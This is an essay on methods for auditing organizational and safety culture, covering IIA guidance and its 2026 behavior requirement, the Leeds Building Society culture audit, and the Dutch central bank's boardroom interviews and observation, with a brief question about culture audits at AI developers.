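# Auditing Organizational and Safety Culture: Methods from Internal Audit and Bank Supervision, and Their Use at AI Companies

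## What internal auditors mean by auditing culture

Internal auditors work inside an organization. They examine how well its managers govern it, handle its risks and run its controls, and they report to its board. Much of their work is checking concrete facts, such as whether two people signed a payment or whether a former employee can still log in. After a run of corporate scandals, boards and regulators began to ask them about the organization's culture, meaning the shared values, beliefs and habits that shape how people in it act. The Chartered IIA, the profession's British body, calls culture "an amorphous concept" in a briefing for audit committees, so it is fair to ask whether anyone can audit it.

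Internal auditors call themselves the "third line" of an organization. The phrase comes from the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international standard-setter, which issued the current version in July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, by the advisory firm CRI, summarizes the three roles. Managers are the first line and own the risks of their daily work. Specialist risk staff are the second line and advise, monitor and challenge the managers. Internal audit is the third line and gives an independent opinion. At a bank, the first line lends the money, the second monitors whether loans stay within the limits, and the third checks the work of both.

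That independence has limits. Internal auditors are the organization's own employees unless it hires an outside firm, and the IIA admits in its practice guide *Auditing Culture* that this makes culture difficult for them to assess. The IIA also wants auditors to be familiar with the organization's unwritten rules, but people who have lived with those rules long enough to know them may well have stopped noticing them.

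### How an engagement works

Internal auditors work in engagements, which are single assignments with their own objectives, scope, tests and conclusion. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) set out the steps. Auditors first settle the criteria, the stated standard for whatever they are examining. They then gather evidence of the condition, its actual state. Any difference between the two is a potential finding, so they look for its cause and judge how much harm it could do. The conclusion is their professional judgment of all the findings together, including whether the controls work.

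A hypothetical maker of hospital infusion pumps has a written procedure that requires an overnight pressure test on every batch before shipping. An auditor pulls the records of forty batches and finds no test result for nine of them, all shipped in the last week of a quarter. The procedure is the criterion, the condition is thirty-one tests out of forty, and the finding is the nine missing tests. The auditor might conclude that the control over shipping fails when a deadline is near.

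An opinion of this kind is assurance, a statement meant to raise the confidence of the board or other stakeholders by comparing existing conditions with established criteria. Internal auditors also give advice, and for advisory work the IIA lets them agree with the client not to use criteria, or even gather evidence for findings. An auditor who runs a workshop on speaking up and then tells the chief executive that participants seemed guarded has given advice. It may be very good advice, but the board cannot treat it as assurance. The IIA notes that when an organization has no adequate criteria, the discussion may lead to advisory work instead. A document titled "culture review" could be either assurance or advice, so the reader has to check which it is.

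### Culture and its relatives

Suppose the pump maker's test team had filled in a questionnaire two months earlier, and nine in ten had agreed that "safety comes first here". They could all have answered honestly. If they trusted whoever was asking, the same people might explain that the test has not caught a fault in years and that a hospital was waiting for its order. In this case, several terms that are often used as synonyms refer to different things.

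| Term | Meaning | At the pump maker |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | The shared values, beliefs and habits that shape how people in an organization act | Among much else, a belief that everyone holds and nobody states: the overnight test is a formality |
| Organizational behavior | The observable choices people make at work | Shipping nine batches without a test |
| Conduct | Behavior in relation to regulators' rules and expectations | A breach, if the regulator requires the test |
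| Risk culture | The part of culture that governs how people notice, discuss, take and limit risk | A habit of leaving missing tests off the agenda of the weekly meeting |
| Safety culture | The part of culture that governs how much weight safety gets against other goals | The delivery date wins when it collides with the test |
| Safety climate | What staff say about safety at a given moment, usually in a questionnaire | Nine in ten agree that safety comes first |

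Usage in the field is looser than the table suggests. The IIA's *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement User Guide* (2025) ties "conduct" to regulation, whereas its *Auditing Culture* uses the word for any visible result of culture. The IIA also acknowledges that organizations use these terms inconsistently, which it attributes to the topic being immature.

Banks use the term "risk culture", while the nuclear, aviation and oil industries use "safety culture". The two overlap, but banks make money by taking risks, so a bank with a healthy risk culture takes them knowingly and within limits. Safety culture, a concept from the nuclear industry, puts safety ahead of other goals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reproduces the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition: the characteristics, attitudes and behaviors of individuals and organizations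 that ensure that safety issues, "as an overriding priority", "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

This wording includes both attitudes and behaviors, so a questionnaire about attitudes can cover only part of it. It also puts safety above other goals, which gives an auditor part of a criterion, but someone still has to judge how much attention a given issue warrants. To make that judgment at a nuclear site, the agency sends people to review documents and procedures and to interview staff about attitudes, understanding of risk, communication, and where resources go.

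### Three levels of culture

The organizational psychologist Edgar Schein offered an explanation of why a questionnaire and a test log can disagree. In his 1985 book *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, as MIT Sloan summarizes it, Schein proposed analyzing a culture on three levels. Artifacts are what a visitor can see or hear, including the offices, technology, dress code, handbook for new staff, and patterns of behavior. Values are the reasons, or rationalizations, for members' behavior. Assumptions lie beneath both, are typically unconscious, and determine how members perceive, think and feel. *The Structure of Culture*, a chapter of the book, treats the assumptions as the essence of a culture, its "DNA", and stated values as what members use to depict the culture to themselves and others.

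At the pump maker, the test log is an artifact, "safety comes first" is a stated value, and the idea that the test is a formality is an assumption. The questionnaire recorded the stated value and the log recorded the behavior. An auditor can only infer the assumption, because neither source contains it.

Schein argued in *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review, that anyone who wants to decipher a culture has to make that inference, from the visible artifacts to the assumptions underneath. This is awkward for auditors, because their most solid evidence is the artifacts. They also had no agreed method to borrow. *Organisational culture* (Schein, 1990) found little agreement on what the concept means or how to observe and measure it.

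### Why culture resists an audit

The IIA requires evidence and paperwork good enough for another informed and competent person to repeat the work and reach the same result. The pump maker's forty records easily meet this standard. But for culture engagements, the IIA recommends auditors who are skilled at reading body language, and the Chartered IIA describes heads of internal audit who combine hard data with "gut feel" and discuss it informally with the chair of the audit committee. A second auditor cannot repeat a judgment based on gut feel, even if it may be right.

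Choosing criteria is no easier. The IIA wants them to be specific and practical. It tells auditors to use the organization's own criteria if they are adequate, and otherwise to agree on better ones with the board or senior management. For culture, the obvious candidates are the organization's stated values or, if it has none, substitutes such as the code of conduct or the risk appetite statement, which sets out how much risk the organization will accept. In Schein's terms, the auditor then compares artifacts with stated values and leaves out assumptions. The people who supply the criteria also do much to form the culture through their example. Most value statements are also too vague to audit against. An auditor can't test "Safety comes first" until someone turns it into a rule, for instance that no batch ships without a test result and that only the head of quality may grant an exception.

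The IIA warns that each site and department may have its own subculture, and that parts of the whole may be constantly changing. If eleven of a company's twelve teams run every test, the company's average can look healthy despite the risk from the team that doesn't. An auditor who samples thinly across the company may miss that team, but spending a month with it wouldn't show the auditor how the other eleven work.

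### The objection, and the auditors' reply

Some accident researchers see a more basic problem than vague criteria. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey to argue that engineers wrongly treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. They argue that culture grows out of an organization's history and distribution of power, and that it influences which safety actions people regard as available, intelligible and legitimate but does not carry out those actions.

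If they are right, a hotline, a training course and a page of values are not components of a safety culture, each with a known effect on risk, and an auditor could check that all of them work yet learn little about the culture as a whole. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about machinery, which can fail because of how its parts interact even when every part meets its specification. They also list performing risk management as an end in itself among the hazards of organizational life. A culture audit could easily become an example of this, and a clean report would then reassure the board when it should be worried.

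Auditors respond by testing how culture affects decisions, rather than testing the culture itself. If the pump maker puts the delivery date ahead of safety, this should eventually show up in skipped tests, exceptions that a manager granted after the fact, or warnings that nobody acted on. The IIA takes this approach in its *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement* (2025), effective December 15, 2026, which makes observable behavior the subject of the audit.

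Kroll and colleagues themselves give the reply some support. They write that a culture may permit a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but that the junior's decision will stand only if the airline has already chosen to accept a cost now to prevent a disaster later. Permission to raise a concern changes little unless the organization has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. An auditor can check whether such an agreement exists, who has the authority to invoke it, and what happened the last five times someone tried.

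This reply only partly answers the objection. It works best for decisions that recur and leave records, and the decision that ends in disaster may come only once. Concerns that nobody raised also leave no record, so an empty hotline log is equally consistent with employees having nothing to report and being afraid to report it. Even with good records, the auditor still has to infer why people acted as they did. Nine missing tests show that this team ships without testing when a deadline is near. The team may regard the test as a formality, but the auditor first has to rule out more mundane explanations, such as a broken test rig or too few testers on the night shift.

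### Four kinds of evidence

Auditors have four main kinds of evidence for that inference. Surveys put the same questions to many staff and give a reading of the climate, although the Chartered IIA cautions that they observe behavior only indirectly and may be skewed where people cannot speak openly. Interviews and observation put the auditor in the room, to hear how people explain their decisions or, as an insurance company's head of audit recommends in the IIA's guide, to watch what executives do and say when the talk turns to risks that have come to pass. Incentive analysis compares what pay, promotion and targets reward with what the organization claims to value. Behavioral indicators are measures from records of what people did, such as how often managers override a control or how many staff fail a phishing test. (The IIA uses the term more broadly and counts survey results among them.)

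None of the four is enough on its own to support a conclusion about culture, and the Chartered IIA considers it dangerous to reduce the work to one set of indicators. Careful auditors therefore triangulate, accepting a conclusion only where several independent kinds of evidence agree. This is consistent with the IIA's general rule that information is more reliable when an auditor obtains it directly or from an independent source, and when other information corroborates it.

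At the pump maker, the survey and the test log conflict, so an auditor can't support an opinion that the safety culture is strong. If the bonus plan pays on quarterly shipments, and testers describe the test in interviews as a formality, three kinds of evidence contradict the survey. The survey is still useful, because it suggests that staff either believe something untrue about their own work or feel obliged to say it, and an auditor would want to know which. The hardest requirement in the definition is that the evidence be independent. If the same frightened people answer the survey and the interview questions, the two count as one kind of evidence.

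Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers already want safety culture audits to be common practice at developers of advanced AI. These companies face commercial pressure to release models by set dates. It is unclear whether an internal audit at such a company could reach a conclusion about its safety culture that the board or outsiders would have good reason to believe.

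## The Institute of Internal Auditors' method and its 2026 requirement

The IIA has given its members two main documents on this work. The practice guide *Auditing Culture* (second edition, July 2024) offers optional advice on how to run an engagement. The *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement*, which the IIA issued on December 15, 2025 and which takes effect a year later, sets rules. The guide starts from the ways companies go wrong, while the requirement starts from the processes a company ought to have.

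### Nine cultural risk factors

In the guide, the IIA draws nine risk factors from the corporate failures of recent decades:

- Management has unreasonable expectations about deadlines, profit or efficiency.
- Employees, internal auditors among them, know too little about how the organization manages its key risks and what those risks could do.
- A rigid hierarchy keeps information from moving up, down and across the organization.
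- People distrust auditors and regulators and do not see what controls are for.
- Employees show hubris, along the lines of "That will not happen here."
- Employees lack accountability, especially in senior management.
- The organization does not enforce its code of conduct and related policies.
- Management or the board refuses to acknowledge information that contradicts its opinions.
- Management disregards laws and regulations that get in the way of its objectives.

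An auditor can check records for several of these factors, such as how often the organization punished breaches of its code or how long a warning took to reach the board. But a list compiled from failures benefits from hindsight. The IIA gives no figures for how often successful companies show the same signs, and tight deadlines and overconfident managers are surely common among them too. A factor on the list is therefore a reason to look further, not yet a finding.

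### Three approaches

The IIA describes three ways to organize the work. In the integrated approach, auditors add questions about culture to every ordinary audit. For example, auditors reviewing payroll also read the department's staff survey results and any ethics complaints about its managers, check whether those managers did what they promised after the last audit, and note how readily they attend interviews. This approach costs little and draws on many parts of the organization, but each audit provides only a little evidence about culture, so someone has to sort the evidence from all the audits by risk factor and look for themes.

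The targeted approach is an audit of selected processes relevant to culture, with objectives tied to the organization's stated values. The IIA's suggested tests vary a lot in quality. In some of the better ones, auditors compare how often managers in similar units override a control, check whether an independent person approved each override, and look for audit issues that managers closed to meet a deadline without fixing the problem. A weaker test, which almost any company could pass, is to check that senior managers' presentations to staff include slides on the desired culture and "doing the right thing".

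Top-down audits start with the board and senior management and work down through every layer to individual employees. The IIA concedes that this is difficult in most organizations because the topic is sensitive and reliable information is hard to get. Its case study is an unnamed global bank that combined all three approaches. The bank sent questionnaires to employees at all levels about cooperation, openness and ethical standards, and gave management a quarterly snapshot of the answers. Its auditors then added a statement on the same three subjects to every engagement, including those unrelated to culture. A Conduct and Values Committee of senior managers reviewed fraud risks, harassment claims, pay and sales practices against monthly metrics. The head of internal audit brought all of this together in one report. The bank evidently managed to run the program, but the IIA names no problem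 that it uncovered or prevented.

Under all three, auditors who helped write the code of conduct or the ethics training should not audit culture. If a small audit team has nobody else, it must disclose the conflict. Some organizations bring in psychologists to conduct or help with the interviews. The IIA refers auditors to a 2015 book from the Dutch central bank for interviewing technique.

### How a hiring delay becomes a cultural finding

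The guide's worked example is an audit of recruitment at an imaginary company. The auditors examine the risk of a "reactive hiring strategy", which presumably means looking for people only once the company needs them. The company has three controls against this. Managers must get their budgets approved on time, hiring requests must match the budget, and vacancies must be advertised promptly.

Managers submitted 100 hiring requests during the year, and the auditors sampled 20. All 20 were on time and matched the budget, but the vacancies were posted an average of 90 days after the request. Requests spent an average of 60 of those days waiting for approval from the human resources (HR) director for that line of business, which was required before a colleague could post the vacancy. By then, according to the IIA, the business had lost 25% of the resources it had budgeted for the year, and production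 suffered. The 25% is consistent with the delay, since 90 days is about a quarter of a year. The HR directors blamed their heavy workloads.

Many audits would end there, with a finding about delay and a recommendation to compare the HR department's staffing with that of similar organizations. In the IIA's version, the auditors return to the nine risk factors and mark three as present: unreasonable expectations, poor knowledge of risk, and a rigid hierarchy. The IIA does not explain the choice, but the reasons are easy to infer. The business units still had to meet production goals with a quarter of the planned resources missing. The HR directors may not have understood how vacancies affect production, and in a less rigid company somebody would probably have complained to them well before day 60.

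The auditors then test whether, during the wait, the units' managers hired temporary staff, outsourced work without proper approval, used illegal labor, or pushed junior employees into jobs they had no training for. They also check whether the HR directors understand the importance of the posts, and they track indicators such as injury-free days, overdue projects and denied purchase orders.

These tests could turn a process finding into a cultural one. The delay alone shows only that the HR department is slow. If three units responded by putting untrained juniors on the production line, the auditors would have evidence of what managers do when a target conflicts with a rule, and of whether anyone felt able to object.

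The example stops before the auditors have any results, so the three factors marked as "present" are hypotheses. During planning, the auditors had linked the hiring risks to rigid hierarchy, hubris and a refusal to hear unwelcome information, but only rigid hierarchy remained on the later list. Revising the factors after seeing evidence is good practice, but the change also suggests how easily an auditor can attach different cultural labels to the same delay. The HR directors' explanation requires no cultural factor. An auditor could test it by checking whether the directors with the fewest requests approved them faster.

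### The Topical Requirement

The IIA admits in its user guide to the *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement* that culture auditing has not been widely adopted, although auditors widely accept that cultural problems often underlie serious control failures. To address this, the IIA shifts the focus from culture to behavior and wants auditors to examine behavioral risk, "the risk that behavior is inconsistent with organizational objectives".

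The auditor therefore judges behavior against objectives that the organization itself sets. If a company's chief objective is to launch a product by June, an engineer who skips a test to meet that date is, on a literal reading, acting consistently with the objective. The requirement also mentions behavior that fails to meet stakeholders' expectations, which would cover some of these cases, and the company may well list safety among its objectives. The auditor must then ask which objective takes priority when two conflict, because the definition does not specify this.

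Of the 15 requirements, four cover governance, four cover risk management and seven cover controls. In the user guide, the IIA uses a case study of a fictional construction company with 50 employees to show that small organizations can meet the requirements. The table lists each requirement beside what the company does.

| What auditors must assess | At the construction company |
|---|---|
| **Governance** | |
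| A. Under board oversight, senior management designs roles that avoid conflicts of interest and unclear decision-making | The senior manager delegates HR to the office manager and projects to site managers |
| B. Individuals and groups are accountable for the behavior expected of them | Managers sign a quarterly statement accepting responsibility for their team's behavior, including on safety rules |
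| C. The organization regularly monitors and challenges whether behavior fits its objectives, and acts on mismatches | Management reviews staff turnover, complaints and safety reports every month |
| D. Policies on behavioral risk are up to date, well communicated and part of daily decisions | Management reviews the code of conduct, safety protocols and anti-bullying guidance every year |
| **Risk management** | |
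| A. The organization has defined how it manages behavioral risk and which behaviors are critical | The company identifies rushing or skipping safety procedures to meet deadlines, favoritism over overtime, and harassment |
| B. Monitoring is adequate and timely, and stakeholders receive the results | Spreadsheets track absences, grievances and safety incidents |
| C. Stakeholders learn of gaps between expected and actual behavior, and of the root causes | When a staff survey reveals a gap, managers present corrective actions at the next meeting |
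| D. The organization closes the gaps with stakeholders' input and measures whether it did enough | Employee representatives, authorities and sometimes key customers comment |
| **Controls** | |
| A. The organization has an approach to finding and reducing risky patterns of behavior | The senior manager holds a "lessons learned" session after any project failure |
| B. The organization sets a clear tone and checks that employees understand it | The senior manager briefs staff every quarter |
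| C. Processes encourage people to report harmful behavior, and include protection | Staff have a locked suggestion box and direct access to the senior manager |
| D. Rewards and penalties fit the objectives and regulations | Modest bonuses depend on teamwork and customer feedback, not just on deadlines |
| E. A process finds, corrects and escalates misaligned behavior | Supervisors give feedback on conduct, and the senior manager investigates misconduct |
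| F. Training supports the desired behavior, and takes place periodically | Staff attend short annual workshops on respect and site safety |
| G. Hiring and onboarding reflect the desired behavior | |

The last cell is empty because the case study does not cover hiring, even though the IIA concludes from it that a small company can apply all 15 requirements. A more serious problem is how much depends on the senior manager, who delegates the work, sets the tone, receives concerns and investigates misconduct, involving "a higher authority" only "if needed". If that manager also sets the deadlines, a worker who sees a colleague skip a safety step can either report it to the person causing the pressure or use the suggestion box, and the IIA does not specify who holds the key to that box.

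In the case study, the company recognizes that staff may skip safety procedures to meet a deadline, and the auditors respond by checking that this risk is in the risk register. They do not, at that point, visit a site to see whether anyone skips the procedures. Most of the 15 requirements likewise have auditors assess how an organization manages behavior, and only indirectly the behavior itself. The objection drawn from Kroll and colleagues, that working components do not add up to a safety culture, applies directly here. Risk management requirement C, on gaps between expected and actual behavior, comes closest to assessing the behavior itself, but it helps only if the company has measured what people do.

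### What the board sees

The IIA suggests a dashboard for the board that separates behavior, driver and outcome data. Behavior data cover what people do, such as what staff report through speak-up channels. Driver data cover the conditions that influence behavior, such as how clear people's roles are. Outcome data cover the results, such as customer complaints. The dashboard should have thresholds that prompt action and should combine figures with material from focus groups and similar sources.

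At the construction company, conflicting targets would be a driver, skipped safety steps the behavior, and injuries the outcome. Because the company has only 50 employees, a year without a serious injury is weak evidence that nobody is skipping steps, so a board that watches only outcomes may not learn of the problem until someone gets hurt. Averaging the three into a single culture score could also hide the problem, because a good injury record could offset a bad reading on targets.

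The 2024 guide includes part of a real quarterly report from a financial technology company. One department declares no appetite for violations of the code of conduct and a low appetite for overdue high-priority audit recommendations. The report tracks large incidents caused by breaches of the code, the share of employees who have not finished their ethics training, critical activities with out-of-date documentation, high-priority recommendations more than 30 days overdue, and violations that led to disciplinary action. A second auditor could recount all of these, but interpreting them is harder. For example, disciplinary cases can increase because conduct got worse or because managers began to enforce the code.

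The Standards require a final communication with the engagement's objectives, scope and conclusions, but they prescribe no format, and the report need not be in writing or carry a rating. For culture, the IIA suggests that auditors might discuss the results with the board once a year, possibly informally, after the head of internal audit has previewed them with management. A preview helps catch factual errors, but it also gives senior managers, who are often part of the subject of a culture audit, a chance to argue for gentler wording before the board has heard anything. An informal discussion also leaves the board with little that anyone could check later.

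### When the requirement binds

The Topical Requirement does not oblige an organization to carry out a culture audit. The IIA's *Comportement organisationnel Exigence thématique* (2025), the French edition of the final text, lists three situations in which the requirement applies: when organizational behavior is the subject of an engagement in the internal audit plan, when auditors identify the topic during another engagement, and when someone requests an engagement on it that was not in the original plan. Auditors who give assurance must then consider all 15 requirements and document why they leave out any of them. For advisory work, the IIA only recommends conformance. Quality assessors will check whether the audit function complied.

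A head of internal audit who judges behavior to be a low risk can therefore leave it out of the plan. But auditors who find a behavioral problem during other work have to consider whether the requirement applies. For example, auditors reviewing cybersecurity might discover that engineers share passwords because the approved process takes too long. Auditors can spread the 15 requirements over several engagements.

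The IIA is a professional association and has no authority over companies. Its briefing for directors, *Organizational Behavior's Impact on Success* (2025), describes the 2026 requirement as baseline requirements "for its members". It does not bind audit functions that don't follow the IIA's Standards, or companies with no internal auditors. An Australian guide to auditing risk culture from the FSC, a financial industry body, is weaker still, because it is voluntary and lets each organization decide whether such an audit is necessary.

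### What the consultation changed

The IIA published a draft in mid-2025 and took comments from July 8 to August 22. It received 405 completed surveys, with 665 specific comments, and seven letters, according to its *Report on the Development and Public Consultation Processes* (2025). Some commenters asked when the requirement would apply and how it fitted with existing frameworks. Others doubted that public bodies and small audit teams could use it, and a third group asked about training and documentation.

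The IIA's *Public Consultation Draft Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement* (2025) gave the board and senior management joint responsibility for roles and accountability. In the final version, the board oversees and senior management acts. The final version also replaced "strategic objectives" with "organizational objectives", which makes it easier to include a goal such as safety that a company might not regard as strategy. The draft's first control requirement was that "behavioral risk reviews are used" to find harmful patterns. The final version requires only that the organization has designed an approach to finding them.

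That last change matters most, because a company can design an approach and barely use it. The IIA says it reworded the requirements to move toward principles. It decided not to hold a second consultation, partly because the requirements had not become stricter. The user guide still includes behavioral risk reviews as an example of what auditors may look for.

### Whether culture needs an audit of its own

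Internal auditors disagree about whether to audit culture separately. Norman Marks writes about audit and risk for the trade site Reworked, where his author page, *Latest Articles by Norman Marks*, lists "Should We Audit Organizational Culture or Behavior?" and "Why Are We Wasting Time on the Term 'Risk Culture'?" A 2015 article in the Journal of Accountancy quotes two supporters of building culture into existing audits instead of auditing it separately. Parillo argues that an audit devoted to culture makes people nervous and produces less accurate answers. Pett asks whether the chief executive, the board or the auditor decides what good culture is.

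Parillo's point is about evidence. An employee who knows that the auditors are judging the culture can prepare an answer, whereas the employee in the hiring example only provides the dates of twenty requests. Pett's point about criteria also applies to the integrated approach, though less visibly, because an auditor who marks "unreasonable expectations" as present after reviewing hiring has also decided what is reasonable.

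The Chartered IIA's then president, an internal auditor in financial services since 1979, took the opposite view in the institute's *View from the top* (2023). The president recalls being shocked by the 2008 financial crisis, when it became clear that banks had ignored many of the auditors' "fantastic recommendations", and explains that auditors had been giving logical advice to people who are often neither logical nor calm. The president therefore wants auditors to work toward behavioral risk reviews, in which they interview people to understand why they behave as they do, and insists that auditors don't need to be psychologists to do this. The draft requirement would have made such reviews a criterion for every organization in scope.

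Both sides want auditors to consider culture, but they disagree on whether a separate culture audit can find something that ordinary audits miss. It plausibly can when the problem lies with the organization's leaders, because auditors reviewing hiring or payroll rarely examine how the board reacts to bad news. In a separate audit, they can also ask people in every department the same questions, which they will not do in a series of unrelated audits. But a separate audit is expensive, and its findings depend heavily on what people are willing to tell a colleague.

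### The Leeds Building Society audit

The internal auditors of Leeds Building Society, a British mutual lender, carried out such an audit and reported to their board in 2015. The FRC's *Leeds Building Society*, a case study from the British regulator responsible for corporate governance, describes the audit. The Chartered IIA, which was already recommending that auditors in financial services cover risk and control culture, had helped to prompt it with a report. The auditors had little guidance, so they devised their own method, and the work took a year.

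The auditors divided the subject into six themes and audited each separately: tone at the top, risk culture, governance, value to members, aspirational values, and "colleague advocacy". For each theme, they listed the controls they expected and those that existed, then sorted them into three groups. "Enablers" were the processes and frameworks that supported the desired culture. "Drivers" were incentives, including recruitment, pay and performance management. The auditors could test most of the controls in these two groups in the usual way, by examining them and collecting evidence. The third group, "belief", covered how employees felt and behaved, which the auditors had to assess by talking to people.

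The auditors spoke to about 200 employees, or 15% of the staff, from the board to the branches and across all grades, departments and locations. Some employees had individual structured interviews and others joined focus groups. Sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes, which took some 200 to 300 hours of the employees' time alone. The auditors explained the purpose of the audit and promised confidentiality. Experienced senior auditors ran the sessions, after training to make sure they ran them consistently. Employees scored their own responses from 1 to 6, and the auditors stored the scores in a database to look for patterns.

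On a separate scale from 1 to 16, employees rated the society's culture between "exacting" and "exonerating". The auditors asked every board member to do the same, and also to say where the culture ought to be. Comparing the ratings could show the board how far its view of the culture was from the employees' view. The method also gave Pett's question a definite answer, because the board decided what good culture was. But this left the auditors without an independent standard. Neither end of the scale is obviously right, and the comparison alone would not have revealed whether the board wanted the wrong culture.

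The audit covered 200 people across every grade and location, which gave it a fair chance of noticing a branch or department that differed from the rest, although it reached few people in any one place. The auditors also compared what people said with evidence about pay, recruitment and governance. The chief executive took responsibility for the culture on the board's behalf and started a program of changes after the report. All employees could read the results and planned actions on the intranet, which gave them some way to notice if nothing happened.

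But the interviewers were the society's own employees, and they knew who was speaking. They promised not to pass on what they heard, which is less protection than anonymity, and colleagues in a focus group hear each other's answers. Fear of criticizing managers could have affected the answers on both scales, so the two scales are not independent evidence. The FRC describes the "belief" tests as covering actual behavior, but they relied on conversations rather than records of what people had done.

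Outsiders can't judge how well the audit worked, because the FRC doesn't report the scores or how far the board and staff disagreed. It also does not mention repeat interviews, which would have shown whether the changes had made a difference. The auditors' next step was to develop cultural indicators for use throughout their 2016 audit plan and report them in a scorecard to the audit committee and the board.

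## Interviews and boardroom observation at the Dutch central bank

The IIA recommends *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015) to auditors for interviewing technique. It comes from De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, which also supervises the country's banks, insurers and pension funds. The book describes how DNB's supervisors question directors about a decision the board has already made, then sit in on a board meeting to watch how the directors treat each other. According to an article on the economics site VoxEU, DNB was the first supervisor in the world to target culture and behavior as risk factors.

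### Why a central bank hired psychologists

Before the 2008 crisis, DNB mainly checked whether institutions had enough capital and cash and whether their operations met the rules. Afterwards it concluded that board structures had often been adequate but that directors had behaved badly within them. One of its examples is the Royal Bank of Scotland's decision to take over the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The British regulator later found that the board had followed the formal process, so an auditor who checked only the paperwork might well have found no problem. But the regulator found no evidence that the board had analyzed the risks in any depth, and a former director saw an element of "group-think" in the decision.

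DNB started its program in 2010. Frank Elderson, then an executive director, recalls that skeptics inside and outside DNB asked whether it was doing consultants' work. DNB hired organizational psychologists and change management experts, who work with each institution's regular supervisors. VoxEU reports that by 2015 they had completed 52 examinations, at 20 banks, 16 insurers, 10 pension funds and 6 trust offices.

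The legal basis for DNB's supervision of culture is a general requirement in the Dutch Financial Supervision Act that banks organize themselves in a way that keeps their operations controlled and sound. DNB makes this more specific with European and international guidelines, under which non-executive directors must be able to challenge executives, and no individual or small group should dominate a board's decisions. These guidelines are close to audit criteria. DNB declines to define the right culture for a bank, but it regards some behavior, such as groupthink, as a risk in any setting. It thus sets a minimum of its own, whereas at Leeds Building Society the board decided what good culture was.

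### Preparing an examination

Most examinations begin with a concern, which may come from an analysis of the whole sector or from the supervisors who already know the institution. One mid-sized firm had a long record of compliance problems, and a fine and a stronger position for risk management had made little difference. Its regular supervisors asked for help because they could not grasp "something about the way these people behave". DNB also runs thematic reviews of one subject, such as decision-making, at several institutions.

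The team first studies the firm's business, governance, staff surveys and codes of conduct, then chooses a central question. Dutch financial institutions have a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which oversees it. At one large institution, the central bank's regular supervisors could not tell which board was in charge. The team decided to focus on the supervisory board, which seemed to act as a go-between for management and the two main shareholders.

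Next, the team selects a strategic decision the board has already made, such as an acquisition or a new product, and collects the minutes, scenario plans and other papers. It presents its approach to the management board in person because it believes a letter would not create enough trust for frank interviews. Trust is hard to build when the board has no right to refuse, and one director described the relationship as "charged".

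Directors then complete a self-assessment of how their board works, which includes questions about their own social skills and ability to reflect. Some have instead sent a CV or a letter saying they do not understand the questions. DNB generally insists on an answer. It suspects that many directors rose through technical ability and are not used to reflecting on themselves, although poorly worded questions could also explain the letters.

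### Interviews about a past decision

The interviews are the core of the method. DNB interviews members of both boards, staff and sometimes the heads of control functions such as risk management and audit. Interviewers work from fixed themes and prepared questions, but they can follow up on whatever comes up. They keep minutes detailed enough to quote from. Meeting face to face lets them see how a director reacts to a question, and the director has to answer without help from anyone else.

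DNB's *Methods for supervising behaviour and culture*, a brochure about its first 30 or so examinations, lists questions for each theme. Several ask about events:

- Has the board ever let an opportunity go, or adjusted its targets, because something did not fit its strategy or values?
- Which interests and risks did the board discuss before this decision, and which did it leave out?
- Who had a vote, whose votes were decisive, and why?

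Almost any chairman will say yes if an interviewer asks, "Do you welcome dissent?" If the interviewer instead asks, "Who argued against the acquisition, and what happened next?", the answer can be compared with the minutes and with the accounts of everyone else who was there. DNB likens its approach to the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan described in 1954 and in which people describe an event that made a difference, for better or worse. DNB also asks opinion questions, such as what makes a good banker, but mainly to explore directors' beliefs.

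During the interview, DNB compares what a director did with what the formal role required. It then looks for relationships and beliefs that might explain the difference, and asks how the director interprets what happened. Interviewers also listen for recurring words. In one examination, directors kept mentioning "respect", so the interviewers asked each one what it meant. They concluded that the board was still at a polite early stage in which directors did not criticize each other directly, and treated this as a risk. Another interviewer might have taken the same word as a sign of a healthy working relationship.

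An anonymous case shows how much supervisors can learn from a single decision. A small institution with serious losses had banned investing in a certain class of shares because it had lost heavily on them before. Its board still approved a proposal that included them, probably to raise profits. The board had not involved risk and compliance staff early on, and the analysis omitted several major risks. The chief executive pushed the proposal through and obstructed further questions. The firm lost a substantial part of its capital.

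The documents are enough to show that the decision breached the firm's own strategy, but not to fully explain why nobody stopped it. DNB attributed the decision to a poorly organized process, the chief executive's dominance and a general optimism, which it thought might have come from expecting the parent company to help. The first two explanations have better support than the third. An examiner who picks a decision that ended badly also has to guard against hindsight, since a board can lose money on a reasonable risk.

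### Watching the board

Two DNB staff attend a board meeting, usually late in the examination. They note how often and how long each person speaks, whose remarks change the discussion, whom the chairman lets speak, and what people do while others talk. They pay little attention to the subject itself. The table sorts examples from the book and the brochure by DNB's four themes.

| Theme | Reassuring | Worrying |
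|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The chairman draws everyone into the discussion and separates main points from side issues | The chairman determines the substance and the others follow |
| Decision-making | The board weighs risks and alternatives openly before it chooses | The board ticks off decisions with very little discussion |
| Communication | Directors listen and ask open questions | A director who asks for clarification hears that he "should read more carefully" |
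| Group dynamics | Directors value and use each other's different strengths | A director's seniority determines how much the others value the contribution |

At one meeting, the chief executive and the finance director whispered to each other several times while the chairman was speaking. The chief executive sat an arm's length from the table with folded arms, and another director stared at the ceiling. The observers suspected a lack of trust. After the meeting, all the directors admitted that there was an atmosphere of distrust.

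One objection to boardroom observation is that people behave differently when a supervisor is in the room. DNB replies that meetings take place fairly naturally, and quotes Alex Wynaendts, then chief executive of the insurer Aegon, who told a Dutch magazine that "within a few minutes it was a totally normal meeting". Wynaendts had reasons to speak well of his company's supervisor, however. The whispering directors are better evidence, because they behaved badly in front of two officials. Good behavior under observation is less informative, since it may be a performance. DNB does not draw major conclusions from one meeting and uses it to firm up a picture that it already has from other sources.

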